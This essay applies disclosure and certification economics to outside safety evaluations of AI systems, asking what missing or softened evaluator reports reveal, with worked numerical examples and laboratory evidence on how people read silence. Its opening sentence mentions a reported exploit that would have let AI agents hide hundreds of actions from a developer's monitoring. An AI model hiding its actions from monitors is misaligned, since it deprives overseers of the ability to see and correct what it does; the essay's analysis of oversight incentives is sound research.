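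Restrictive terms didn't keep all the bad news private in the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The public summary described an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Channel NewsAsia's report on the review (2026). But readers can't tell whether the findings that stayed private were worse.

### Doubt about whether anyone looked

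A missing report is a warning sign only if readers had reason to expect one. Suppose they think there is an even chance that no evaluation took place, regardless of how safe the system is. If no report appears, the probability that the system is dangerous is 13.9%, the same as it was with the lawyers. Half of all systems lack a report because nobody wrote one, and readers can't distinguish these from systems whose reports were blocked.

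In the Dye model, p is the chance that an evaluation took place multiplied by the chance that the developer could publish the result. If both are 90%, p is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The cut-off then rises from 0.24 to 0.30, so more developers with poor results can stay quiet. Announcing that the evaluation took place brings the cut-off back to 0.24. Dye found a similar effect in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which models investors who bid for a firm and may learn whether it has received information. The more likely they are to know, the lower the cut-off below which the firm withholds its news.

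A developer that expects a poor result therefore has a reason to keep the evaluation itself secret. If the evaluator withdrew after testing had begun and didn't say so publicly, the developer would get the same protection.

The even chance in the first example is generous to developers, because it assumes that the decision to hold an evaluation is unrelated to safety. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies usually choose whether to be evaluated, and companies may have a fair idea of how their systems will do. Suppose 60% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones are evaluated. A system with no report then has a 16.9% chance of being dangerous. This is higher than the earlier 13.9%, because dangerous systems are now less likely to be evaluated, but still far below the 40% chance when everyone knows an evaluation took place.

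### When news comes from elsewhere

Silence can mean something different after a leak. Libgober and colleagues study investors who see outside news that is either true or pure noise, while a manager who may know the truth stays silent. The silence makes bad news more believable, since a manager who knew that things were better would probably have said so. Investors trust good news less, because if it were true and the manager knew it, the manager would have published it. A more flattering rumour can even lower the firm's price.

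The same reasoning would apply to an anonymous post about an AI evaluation. If the post claims that an evaluator found a serious danger, and a developer that is free to publish the report doesn't respond, readers should give the claim more weight. If the post claims that the results were excellent, readers should wonder why the developer hasn't released them. A known gag weakens both inferences, because the developer or evaluator might have been unable to reply.

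Leaks may also make developers quieter. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) examines outside news that is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed, as a leak from inside a company would be. It finds that such news leads managers to disclose less. Managers with middling news disclose it only some of the time, and more often the better it is, so an outsider can't conclude from silence that the result fell below a single cut-off.

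Jung and Kwon noticed that a late reply can also be revealing. If investors learn bad news independently, and managers then publish information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding that information. A developer that releases a mediocre evaluation a day after a damaging leak corrects the rumour, but also shows that it had been withholding the report.

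Adding more evaluators doesn't guarantee more openness. Kartik and colleagues consider several parties who each hold separate evidence on the same question. If hiding evidence carries a penalty, each party discloses more when the others are likely to speak. If publishing is burdensome, each discloses less, because a party with a fairly good result expects the others' evidence to soften readers' suspicions about its silence. With neither the penalty nor the burden, the others' presence doesn't change what each discloses. The model assumes that every party wants to push opinion in a known direction, which is doubtful for evaluators. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's use of four assessors won't by itself make any one of them more forthcoming.

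### Evaluators who keep their promises

A serious objection to drawing conclusions from silence is that it can punish evaluators for being trustworthy. An evaluator may sign a confidentiality agreement in good faith and keep to it, but readers may still treat its silence as a sign of guilt. Evaluators who care about their reputation might then refuse such agreements and lose access, and less careful organisations would take their place.

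Developers have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality. Reuters reported that companies fear evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues think that non-disclosure agreements and rules about copies and notes may make developers more comfortable giving broad access. But they add that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the credibility of its work.

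An evaluator that accepts limits on what it can publish in exchange for deep access can tell the public more than one that refuses them. The chance that the public hears of a danger is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that the evaluator can publish what it found. With deep access, the evaluator in the example finds 60% of dangers, and if it can publish half of what it finds, the public hears of 30%. If it would get only shallow access without a confidentiality agreement, it might find 20% of dangers and publish them all. The absence of a warning would then leave the estimated risk at 8.2%, compared with 7.2% under deep access and the partial gag.

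The objection is right that confidentiality is often reasonable and that evaluators don't deserve blame for honouring it. But a reader can judge the system without judging the evaluator. If a missing favourable report raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous to 40%, that estimate is the same whether the evaluator stayed silent out of cowardice or argued for publication and lost.

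It could also be unfair to accuse the evaluator of concealing a danger whenever a report is missing. In the same example, reports are missing for 150 of the 1,000 systems. The evaluator found a danger in 60 of them, and its work on the other 90 was inconclusive, so the accusation would be wrong three times out of five. When the lawyers block half of all reports, 575 are missing and the evaluator knows of a danger in only 60 of those cases, so the accusation would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

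Separating the two judgments doesn't fully protect the evaluator. A developer that loses customers over a missing report may blame the evaluator and not invite it back, even though nobody has accused the evaluator of anything.

Readers can also fairly criticise an evaluator for the terms it agreed to at the start. Accepting a blanket confidentiality agreement in return for deep access is defensible. Signing a contract that lets the developer publish praise and block criticism is harder to defend, because the evaluator could foresee how the public would be misled.

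## What an endorsement is worth when criticism is costly

Although a missing report can worry readers a great deal, a favourable one doesn't always reassure them much. Its value depends on how often a dangerous system would have received the same report. Readers learn nothing about the system from praise that the evaluator would have given whatever it found.

In the running example, with its invented numbers, an evaluator that is free to publish endorses 810 of the 900 safe systems and the 40 dangerous ones whose danger it misses. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44, and an endorsed system has a 40 in 850 chance of being dangerous, or 4.7%. (That is slightly above the 4.3% for a system that has merely drawn no warning, because in this example the evaluator's work is inconclusive only on safe systems.)

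Now suppose the evaluator fears losing access and softens half of its 60 adverse findings into endorsements. It can do this without inventing anything, by describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement and putting it after two pages of praise. It then endorses 30 more dangerous systems, so 70 of the 880 endorsed systems are dangerous, or 8.0%. An endorsement now lowers the original 10% risk by only a fifth, compared with more than half when the evaluator was free. If the evaluator softened five in every six adverse findings, it would endorse dangerous and safe systems at the same rate, and readers should ignore its endorsements.

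An evaluator's endorsements become less reliable when it softens its criticism, but not when it stays silent. If it publishes nothing when it dares not criticise, the only dangerous systems it endorses are still the 40 it misjudged, and the 4.7% figure for its endorsements stays the same however many adverse findings it withholds. So long as readers know that the evaluation took place, an evaluator under pressure therefore serves them better by refusing to publish than by publishing a gentler version.

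### Several evaluators and one published report

A developer can weaken an endorsement even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose it asks three independent, free evaluators and publishes only a favourable result. A dangerous system gets no favourable result only if all three evaluators find the danger, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. So 78.4% of dangerous systems get an endorsement, along with 99.9% of safe ones. A reader who sees the endorsement should put the risk that the system is dangerous at 8.0%, the same figure as for the evaluator that softened half of its findings.

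| Evaluators asked | Chance of danger if the developer publishes one favourable report and hides the rest | Chance of danger if it publishes every report and all are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 0.2% |

Extra evaluators help readers only if the developer can't hide their results. The table also assumes that the evaluators make unrelated mistakes. If they all work from the same limited material, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the figures in both columns move back towards 4.7%.

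Readers often don't know which row applies. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes a president of Moody's, a bond-rating agency, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal but weren't hired to rate it. Secrecy about unreleased AI models creates the same problem.

An endorsement's value depends partly on which evaluator the developer chooses. If the developer picks one that finds only 20% of dangers, an honest endorsement leaves the risk at 9.0%. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may try a demanding certifier first if a failure there would stay secret. An endorsement from an easier evaluator could therefore follow an undisclosed failure with a stricter one.

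### When statements cost nothing

Outsiders can't check an evaluator's overall verdict on an unreleased model. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a speaker and a listener want different things and lying carries no direct penalty, the speaker in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the evaluator wants readers to overestimate it by 0.1 to keep the developer friendly. If readers believed exact scores, an evaluator that measured 0.5 would report 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the evaluator would add more, and readers could no longer infer quality from exact scores.

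Two broad verdicts can survive. Call them "concerns" and "no serious concerns", with the boundary between them at a. Readers who hear the first expect a quality of a/2, and readers who hear the second expect (1 + a)/2. An evaluator whose measurement falls exactly on the boundary must be equally content with either verdict. If it dislikes errors in both directions equally, its preferred estimate, a + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two:

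a + 0.1 = [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] ÷ 2

This gives a = 0.3. Readers who see "concerns" learn that quality is below 0.3, while those who see "no serious concerns" learn only that it is between 0.3 and 1. The praise is less precise because the evaluator is more inclined to give it.

Crawford and Sobel found, under some further assumptions, that a speaker can convey more when its interests are closer to the listener's. In this example, an evaluator that wanted an overestimate of 0.02 could use up to five distinct verdicts, while one that wanted 0.25 or more couldn't convey anything. A nonprofit that studies AI risk presumably wants readers to be roughly right, so its verdicts should be more informative than a developer's own. The theory stops applying once a report contains something others can check.

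### Advisers who are afraid of looking biased

An evaluator may distort its advice even if it agrees completely with its readers about what matters. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines an adviser who is either honest or biased towards one answer, and a decision-maker who can't tell which. His first example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, her listeners will think it more likely that she is racist and give less weight to her later advice, so she may recommend the policy anyway.

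Applied to AI, the suspicion might be that an evaluator favours developers and would call any system safe. Let the system be equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the evaluator's tests be right three-quarters of the time, and readers think there is an even chance that it is honest. Leave its future reputation aside for now. If the evaluator reports danger, readers know it must be honest, and they raise the probability of danger from 50% to 75%. If it reports safety, it may simply be biased, and Morris's formula gives

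probability of safety = (1 − h + h × t) ÷ (2 − h)

where h is the chance that the adviser is honest and t the chance that its test is right. With h = 0.5 and t = 0.75, the answer is 58%. The criticism moves readers by 25 percentage points and the praise by 8.

An honest evaluator that wants readers to listen next time has a reason to report dangers it hasn't found. If honest evaluators always report what they find and biased ones always say "safe", correctly calling a system safe lowers readers' trust in the evaluator from 50% to 43%, and wrongly calling it safe lowers that trust to 20%. Reporting danger raises trust to 100%, even if the system later proves safe. Morris shows that if an honest evaluator cares enough about later decisions, its statements carry no information, because readers know it would report danger whatever it found.

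Morris's adviser is unpaid, so the model fits nonprofit evaluators better than theories that depend on fees do. But evaluators are also suspected of exaggerating dangers, and an honest evaluator worried about that would play down its findings. Morris notes that when advisers might be biased in either direction, they can still report honestly if only two messages are possible. With more possible messages, he expects reports to cluster in the middle. A heavily hedged report could therefore come from fear of seeming biased rather than from mixed evidence.

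Two features of the model limit how far it applies. Concern for reputation is certain to destroy the information only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, so an evaluator that had found something catastrophic would have less reason to distort its report. Morris also assumes that the adviser's information is uncertain and that nobody can ever prove what it was. If an evaluator could later produce its test records, concern for reputation would encourage honesty instead.

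### Certifiers who reveal little

A certifier can also profit from saying very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn what sellers know and then choose what to tell buyers. In the settings he considered, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

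*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes a version in which the certificate is blank. Every seller except the worst buys it, because customers assume that a seller without one is the worst. On the five-grade scale from earlier, a certifier could sell the same blank certificate to any developer for a fee of 2.5. If developers with grades 2 to 5 buy it, customers value a certified system at the average, 3.5, and an uncertified one at 1. After the fee, each certified developer keeps 1, the same as it would have had without a certificate. The certifier takes all the gain, and customers learn only that a certified system isn't a 1.

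A nonprofit that charges developers nothing can't make money this way, but its name in a developer's safety document can still work much like a blank certificate. Once every serious developer lists outside testers, a developer that leaves them out looks bad, but readers learn little from seeing them listed. Such a listing also gives developers little reason to build safer systems. *Opacity and honest certification* makes the general point that producers have an incentive to invest in quality only if the certifier reveals information.

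Nonprofit certifiers may have a more respectable reason to be vague. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) considers a certifier that aims only to inform the public but needs firms to volunteer. A firm with a middling product won't bother to get certified if its middling score will be published, but it may take part if it can get the same "pass" as better firms.

Their simplest case has quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under exact scoring, a firm of quality x gains x − x/2 by taking part, since buyers value the firms that stay out at x/2. If taking part costs 0.4, only firms above 0.8 volunteer. Coarser schemes attract more firms, and the public's estimates improve:

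| Grading scheme | Firms that take part | Average squared error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| A plain pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen found a matching pattern in environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. They concede that governments may choose to mandate labels where quality is easiest to measure.

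Since most AI evaluation is voluntary, a bare "no serious problem" doesn't prove that the developer has captured the evaluator. But this argument assumes that the evaluator applies its pass mark honestly. A one-line verdict also makes it easier to soften a finding, because readers can't see how close the system came to failing. AI evaluators usually don't publish a pass mark in advance, so readers can't tell what a pass means.

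Evaluators are useful largely because they can discover things that the developer doesn't know. But in Celik and Strausz's model, a certifier that maximises profit reveals all of the seller's private knowledge while restricting new test data, sometimes to nothing. New data help good sellers most, so producing them means the certifier has to leave those sellers more of the profit to stop them from choosing the certificate meant for weaker ones. An evaluator that charges no fees doesn't have this reason to restrict new data. If it publishes little, it is more likely to be short of access, time or permission.

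### Raters chosen and paid by the company they rate

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Bolton and colleagues are much more pessimistic about credit rating agencies, which are usually paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. In their model, an agency sets a fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and no issuer wants to publish a bad one, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good rating.

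The agency loses its future business if the investment fails and investors discover that the agency knew better. It therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss. Suppose its future business is worth ten fees. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is half a fee, so the agency inflates the rating. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is two fees, so it rates the investment honestly.

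Some investors in the model are sophisticated, while others take ratings at face value and draw no conclusion when a rating is missing. When there are more trusting investors, a good rating is worth more and agencies are more tempted to inflate their ratings. A second agency gives the issuer another chance to find a good rating to show trusting investors, so two agencies often serve the market worse than one.

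The disagreement with Lizzeri comes mostly from timing. His certifiers commit to a rule for what they will disclose before sellers approach them. The rating agencies do not, and the issuer chooses after seeing the results. Competition among AI evaluators is more likely to help readers if developers agree to publication before testing starts, and may make things worse if developers can read the reports first and pick one.

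An unpaid evaluator like METR has no fee to lose, but it can lose its next evaluation. Bolton and colleagues find that credit rating agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for large or repeat customers. They cite an American regulator's sample in which 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in securities backed by risky mortgages. Even fewer companies build the most advanced AI systems, so an evaluator that offends one of them could lose a large part of its work.

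Bolton and colleagues also tested a reform that made issuers pay before learning the rating. It removed the agency's reason to inflate ratings but didn't stop issuers from shopping for a better one, so they argue that every rating an issuer requests should have to be published. Unpaid evaluation resembles that reform only if the developer's decision to invite an evaluator back doesn't depend on the evaluator's last verdict.

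### When reputation outweighs access

The rating agencies' usual defence was that a false rating would ruin their reputation, their main asset. Evaluators can make the same argument. If a system they endorsed causes serious harm, readers may stop believing them, donors may leave, and even developers may lose interest, since an endorsement nobody believes is no use to them.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined whether that fear is enough to keep an agency honest. According to Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, they found that it is if the agency would also lose enough income from other work. Elamin doubts that damage to an agency's reputation in one line of work carries over so fully to the others. After the 2008 crisis, Moody's revenue from rating complex securities fell substantially, but its revenue from other ratings dipped only slightly and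 soon recovered.

Elamin puts more weight on whether anyone can check a rating. In his model of repeated dealings, if nobody ever checks, the agency doesn't reveal everything it knows in any stable outcome, however much it values future business. If investors have some chance of learning the truth each time, full honesty becomes possible for a sufficiently patient agency. An impatient agency can't sustain it even if investors always learn the truth. He uses this to explain why agencies rated ordinary corporate bonds fairly well but failed on complex securities, whose contents outsiders could barely see.

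For an AI evaluator, the comparison could look like this:

chance of losing access × value of access, against chance of exposure × value of reputation

Suppose an evaluator values its access at 10 and its reputation at 40, and believes that honest criticism carries a 30% chance of losing the access. Criticism then has an expected loss of 3. Softening the criticism hurts the evaluator's reputation only if the danger becomes visible (say 50%), does so soon enough to matter to the evaluator (40%), and outsiders can trace it to something the evaluator should have reported (30%). Together, these give a 6% chance of exposure and an expected loss of 2.4, so the evaluator does better by softening. If a detailed report raised the chance of tracing from 30% to 80%, the expected loss from softening would be 6.4, and the evaluator would do better by being honest.

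Reputation should therefore work best for dangers that show up quickly and in public. If an evaluator endorses a system's defences against hackers and somebody breaks them the next week, everyone can see that the endorsement was mistaken. Reputation works much less well for a system's ability to help with a biological attack, because such an attack may never happen even if the system is dangerous, or may happen years later without anyone learning which tools the attacker used. Reputation also offers little protection against a disaster so large that nobody afterwards would care about an evaluator's record.

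Even an obvious failure is difficult to attribute to an evaluator, which can often say that it had only a few days, saw an earlier version or tested for something else. These limits are usually real, and honest evaluators should state them. But the more narrowly an evaluator describes its work, the less of its reputation it risks on the endorsement. A favourable sentence surrounded by such limits should therefore reassure readers less than a specific claim that a later failure could disprove.

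This comparison leaves out evaluators who want to tell the truth for its own sake. Many people who join a safety nonprofit probably do, and they would be reluctant to soften a criticism even if nobody would ever find out. Outsiders can't measure that reluctance, but an evaluator's record of criticising developers it depended on is some evidence of it.

### Why a dependent evaluator's criticism counts for more

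When an evaluator depends on continued access, criticism is riskier for it than praise, so readers should treat the two differently. So far, the evaluator in the example has raised no false alarms. Suppose it now wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe systems. An evaluator that is free to speak then criticises 60 dangerous systems and 45 safe ones, so a criticised system has a 57% chance of being dangerous.

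If a dependent evaluator dropped half of these criticisms at random, it would publish half as many about dangerous systems and half as many about safe ones, so the chance that a publicly criticized system is dangerous would still be 57%. Criticism would be rarer but no less believable. In practice, an evaluator is more likely to drop the doubtful criticisms and keep those it could defend to an angry developer. If the ones it keeps cover 30 dangerous systems and 9 safe ones, that chance rises to 77%.

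How much weight published criticism deserves depends on who filters it. A developer with an approval right might block the most damaging findings and leave minor complaints in place to make the report look independent. In that case, readers should give the published criticism less weight and shouldn't assume that the report includes the worst finding.

Criticism can also serve the critic. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model rating agencies that publish unfavourable ratings that companies did not request. This shows investors that an agency can resist inflating its ratings, and it lets the agency charge higher fees by threatening companies with an unfavourable rating if they refuse to buy one. An AI evaluator that takes no fees has no use for the threat, but it might still want to look tough. The least risky way to do that is to criticise a developer that has never given it access. Such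 criticism may be correct, but criticism of a developer whose permission the evaluator needs for its next evaluation deserves more weight.

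## Experiments on how people read silence

The calculations so far mostly assume that readers work out correctly who stays silent and why. Jin and colleagues tested that assumption with a laboratory game that removes most of the usual reasons for keeping quiet. They circulated a first draft in 2015, ran more sessions, and published the final version in an economics journal in 2021.

### The secret-number game

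In each round, a computer pairs players at random and draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It shows the number to one player, the sender, who can report it or skip. The sender can't lie, because the computer passes on the actual number. The other player, the receiver, sees either the number or a blank space, then guesses the number to the nearest half. Everyone knows that a blank space means the sender chose to skip.

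The players earn units of an experimental currency, which they later exchange for dollars:

receiver's pay = 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

sender's pay = 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

The receiver does best by guessing correctly. The sender does best when the guess is high, whatever the number is. A sender with a 1 loses 29 units if the receiver guesses 1, but earns 17 if the guess is 2 and 57 if it is 3. (The players saw a table of payoffs, so they didn't have to work with the formulas.)

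If the unraveling argument held, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank. Jin and colleagues ran their main sessions at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds. Some kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random. One group also learned the true number after every round.

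| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders with a 1 who reported it | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported it | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders with a 4 who reported it | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders with a 5 who reported it | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
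| True average number after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Silent senders tended to have low numbers. Among players with fixed roles, about half of the silent senders had a 1, compared with a fifth of all senders. Receivers partly understood this. If they had ignored the silence, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. They guessed 2.24 on average, while the silent senders' numbers averaged 1.73, so receivers made about three-fifths of the correct adjustment.

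Senders took advantage of the difference. After the last round, senders with fixed roles estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, close to the actual average of 2.24. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to earn more by hiding it than by reporting it, and most hid it. But almost a fifth of senders with a 3 mistakenly kept quiet, although a typical receiver would then guess lower than 3.

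Jin and colleagues found a similar result when they changed the setting. Among 212 students at New York University, guesses after silence were 0.45 too high on average, compared with 0.48 for the equivalent group at Harvard. When the game had ten possible numbers instead of five, guesses were 0.80 too high.

### Wrong beliefs or a missing step

A receiver who sees a blank space might guess too high because she misjudges how often senders report each number, or because she has roughly the right idea but fails to use it. To separate these explanations, Jin and colleagues asked the 120 players in the group with changing roles and no feedback to estimate the reporting rates. The median estimates were 3.5% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3, 95% for a 4 and 100% for a 5. These players underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, but they had the general pattern right.

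Bayes' rule shows what someone with those median beliefs should have guessed. Such a person thinks that a sender with a 1 stays silent 96.5% of the time, a sender with a 2 stays silent 80% of the time, and so on, which gives

(0.965 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.965 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.84

The true average was 1.80, so those beliefs were nearly good enough to produce the right guess. But the same players guessed 2.28 on average. When the researchers did this calculation for each player separately, people's most common guess was 0.35 higher than their own beliefs implied. Most of the error seems to have come from players not working out what their beliefs implied.

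A second test removed the need to know anything about other people by having 38 players at New York University guess a number that they themselves had hidden in an earlier round. They guessed 0.34 higher than the average of the numbers they had hidden. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the skill a receiver needs as accounting for selection in the information she sees, which these players didn't fully do even though they had done the selecting.

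Neither test is conclusive. The players stated their beliefs after the game and earned nothing for accuracy, and the test with hidden numbers was small. People may also have changed their habits during the 45 rounds. In their 2018 revision, Jin and colleagues emphasized mistaken beliefs more, because receivers in all three groups underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. Players whose stated beliefs were more trusting also guessed higher. Both errors probably contribute.

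Economists have a simple model of the missing step, called cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005. A "cursed" reader's estimate is a weighted average of the correct inference and the estimate she would make if silence meant nothing. For players with fixed roles, a weight of 0.4 on ignoring the silence fits the averages:

0.6 × 1.73 + 0.4 × 3 ≈ 2.24

Perhaps few receivers reasoned in this halfway manner. In the New York sessions, about 20% of guesses after a silence were 1, the most suspicious guess possible, and about 18% were 3. Roughly three-quarters of the variation in guesses was between people, so some receivers were consistently suspicious and others consistently trusting.

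Jin and colleagues also considered whether receivers guessed high for reasons unrelated to inference. They calculate that a plausible degree of caution, which would move guesses toward the middle to avoid a large loss, would raise the best guess only from about 1.62 to 1.67. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the high guesses either. If receivers had been guessing high to help senders, their guesses should have fallen when they no longer affected anyone else's pay, but the guesses of 26 players in that situation rose slightly. The rise could have been chance, but it is weak evidence that some people had been guessing low to punish senders for keeping quiet. Raising the pay tenfold didn't significantly reduce receivers' percentage losses.

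Some receivers may have thought that a human sender had skipped by accident or hadn't understood the game. Jin and colleagues therefore had 34 people play against a computer and told them it would choose whatever earned it the most. In this small test, that hardly made people more suspicious. Their usual guess fell by only 0.10, which could have been chance. The result matters for AI developers because readers might expect a large company to manage its silences more carefully than a student would.

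### Learning from feedback

Receivers who learned the true number after each round improved a lot. Their guesses after silence were 0.30 too high in the first 15 rounds and only 0.03 too high in the last 15. Players with fixed roles and no feedback didn't improve. Their guesses were 0.51 too high in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 too high in the last 15.

Jin and colleagues conclude that, with feedback, play eventually converged to the unraveling prediction. This slightly overstates the convergence, because senders still hid a third of the 2s in the last five rounds, though there were only 36 of them. Receivers had learned what silence meant, but it still didn't always mean the lowest number.

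Experience as a sender helped receivers much less than feedback did. People who switched roles hid their own low numbers as senders, but as receivers they still guessed too high when other senders stayed silent.

The evidence on general statistics is mixed. In the 2015 draft, Jin and colleagues reported that receivers guessed better after seeing how often senders had reported each number. In the 2018 revision, 210 people saw the same kind of information, and their guesses did not change significantly. In the group that had received no feedback, the average guess after a silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before people saw the figures and 2.17 in the five rounds after. An annual table of how many AI evaluations ended without a report might therefore help readers less than its authors hope.

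Jin and colleagues suggest that buyers learn more easily about qualities they notice at once, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, than about less noticeable ones, such as the fat content of a salad dressing. AI systems have both kinds of quality. A customer soon discovers whether a model writes working code, so a developer gains little by hiding poor coding results. But a reader who worried too little about a missing report on biological weapons might never discover the mistake, and would then have no reason to be more suspicious next time.

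### Bidders, vague statements and complicated reports

Some older experiments did produce unraveling. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) had sellers decide whether to reveal an item's quality to buyers who bid against each other. Jin and colleagues recount that both the prices and the quality of the undisclosed items unraveled. Differences in design make the conflict with later results smaller than it seems. Earlier studies generally gave players feedback after each round, and bidding makes the price depend on the highest bidders rather than the average guess.

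In another experiment, by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), several workers competed for pay by choosing whether to reveal their productivity, and a computer played the employer by a fixed rule. The workers still revealed less than theory predicts. No person was interpreting their silence, so naive readers don't explain the whole shortfall. Some people with information worth revealing fail to see that revealing it would help them. A developer might make the same mistake, which is a small reason not to treat every missing report as a calculated decision.

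Real developers can also be vague. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) let senders tell the truth, lie or send a vague message. According to Jin and colleagues, senders with middling information sometimes chose to be vague, and receivers didn't draw the correct inferences from it, unlike Grossman's buyer of apples, who assumes the least that a vague statement allows. Readers told only that "external experts tested the model" may make a similar mistake and picture an average test.

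A sender can also hide bad news inside a full and truthful report. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The researchers suggest that receivers may not realise senders use complexity on purpose, or may overestimate their ability to cope with it. So requiring developers to publish everything would not be enough if they could bury the important result in 200 pages of tables.

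### How trusting readers stop the unraveling

The same mistake changes what developers choose to publish. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quality of AI systems runs evenly from 0 to 1, every developer has a report, and publishing it is free. Readers put a weight w on treating silence as meaningless. If developers below some cut-off x stay silent, the correct value of a silent system is x/2, while the average of all systems is 1/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so

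x = (1 − w) × x/2 + w × 1/2

which gives

x = w ÷ (1 + w)

Fully sceptical readers have w = 0, so the cut-off is 0 and every developer publishes. With w = 0.4, the weight from the laboratory, the cut-off is 0.29, so developers with the worst 29% of systems stay silent. Readers value those systems at 0.29, but their true average is 0.14.

This formula has the same form as the cut-off in Dye's model, s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the square root of the share of developers who can't publish. A weight of 0.4 therefore has the same effect on the cut-off as if 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of developers couldn't publish. The two problems also add to each other. If one developer in ten can't publish, the cut-off is 0.24 with sceptical readers and 0.35 with readers this trusting.

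A reader who knows that a developer has a report and is free to release it should usually lean towards suspicion when the developer stays silent. In the New York sessions, the best guess after a silence was 1.5, which earned 98.5 units on average. Jin and colleagues calculate that a receiver who assumed the worst and guessed 1 would earn only 1.8 units less, while one who guessed 3, as though the silence meant nothing, would earn 25.8 less.

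### How far the game resembles an AI evaluation

That advice depends on the rules of the game, which fit a developer better than an evaluator. The sender always had the number, could always report it, and always wanted a high guess, but an evaluator may not meet any of these conditions. A receiver who had learned from 45 rounds of feedback to guess about 1.5 after a silence would be badly wrong about an evaluator under a blanket confidentiality agreement. The game can't show whether people would distinguish between chosen and required silence, because senders were silent only by choice.

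People also stay silent for reasons other than hiding bad news. In an experiment on lying by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009), senders could tell the truth, lie or stay silent. Jin and colleagues note that some chose silence even though it cost them money. An evaluator that publishes nothing rather than a softened report is making a similar choice, and a reader who assumed it was hiding bad news would misjudge it.

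The laboratory results may understate how trusting the public is. Receivers saw a blank space and had to guess the missing number before they could continue. Nobody asks an AI company's customers to guess what an unpublished report contains, and many won't know that one was due. On the other hand, the players had no help, while journalists and rival companies can tell the public that a report is missing. Jin and colleagues warn that it is hard to apply the size of their effects to real markets, where many other things influence what people disclose and believe. The weight of 0.4 helps show how the mechanism works, but it isn't an estimate of how the public reads a missing AI evaluation.

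## Market records of withheld reviews and dependent analysts

Film studios play something close to Jin and colleagues' secret-number game, but for much higher stakes. A studio has a fair idea of how good its film is because it almost always shows it to test audiences. It usually shows critics the film early so their reviews are ready when it opens. Sometimes it keeps critics out until the public has started buying tickets, which the trade calls a cold opening.

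### Films that critics couldn't see in advance

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, asked whether audiences infer low quality when a studio withholds a film from critics. Films suit the question because most innocent reasons for withholding them, such as cost, don't apply. An earlier draft of the paper points out that showing a film to critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) quotes a publicity veteran who acknowledged that when critics don't get to see a film, the studio has decided they won't like it.

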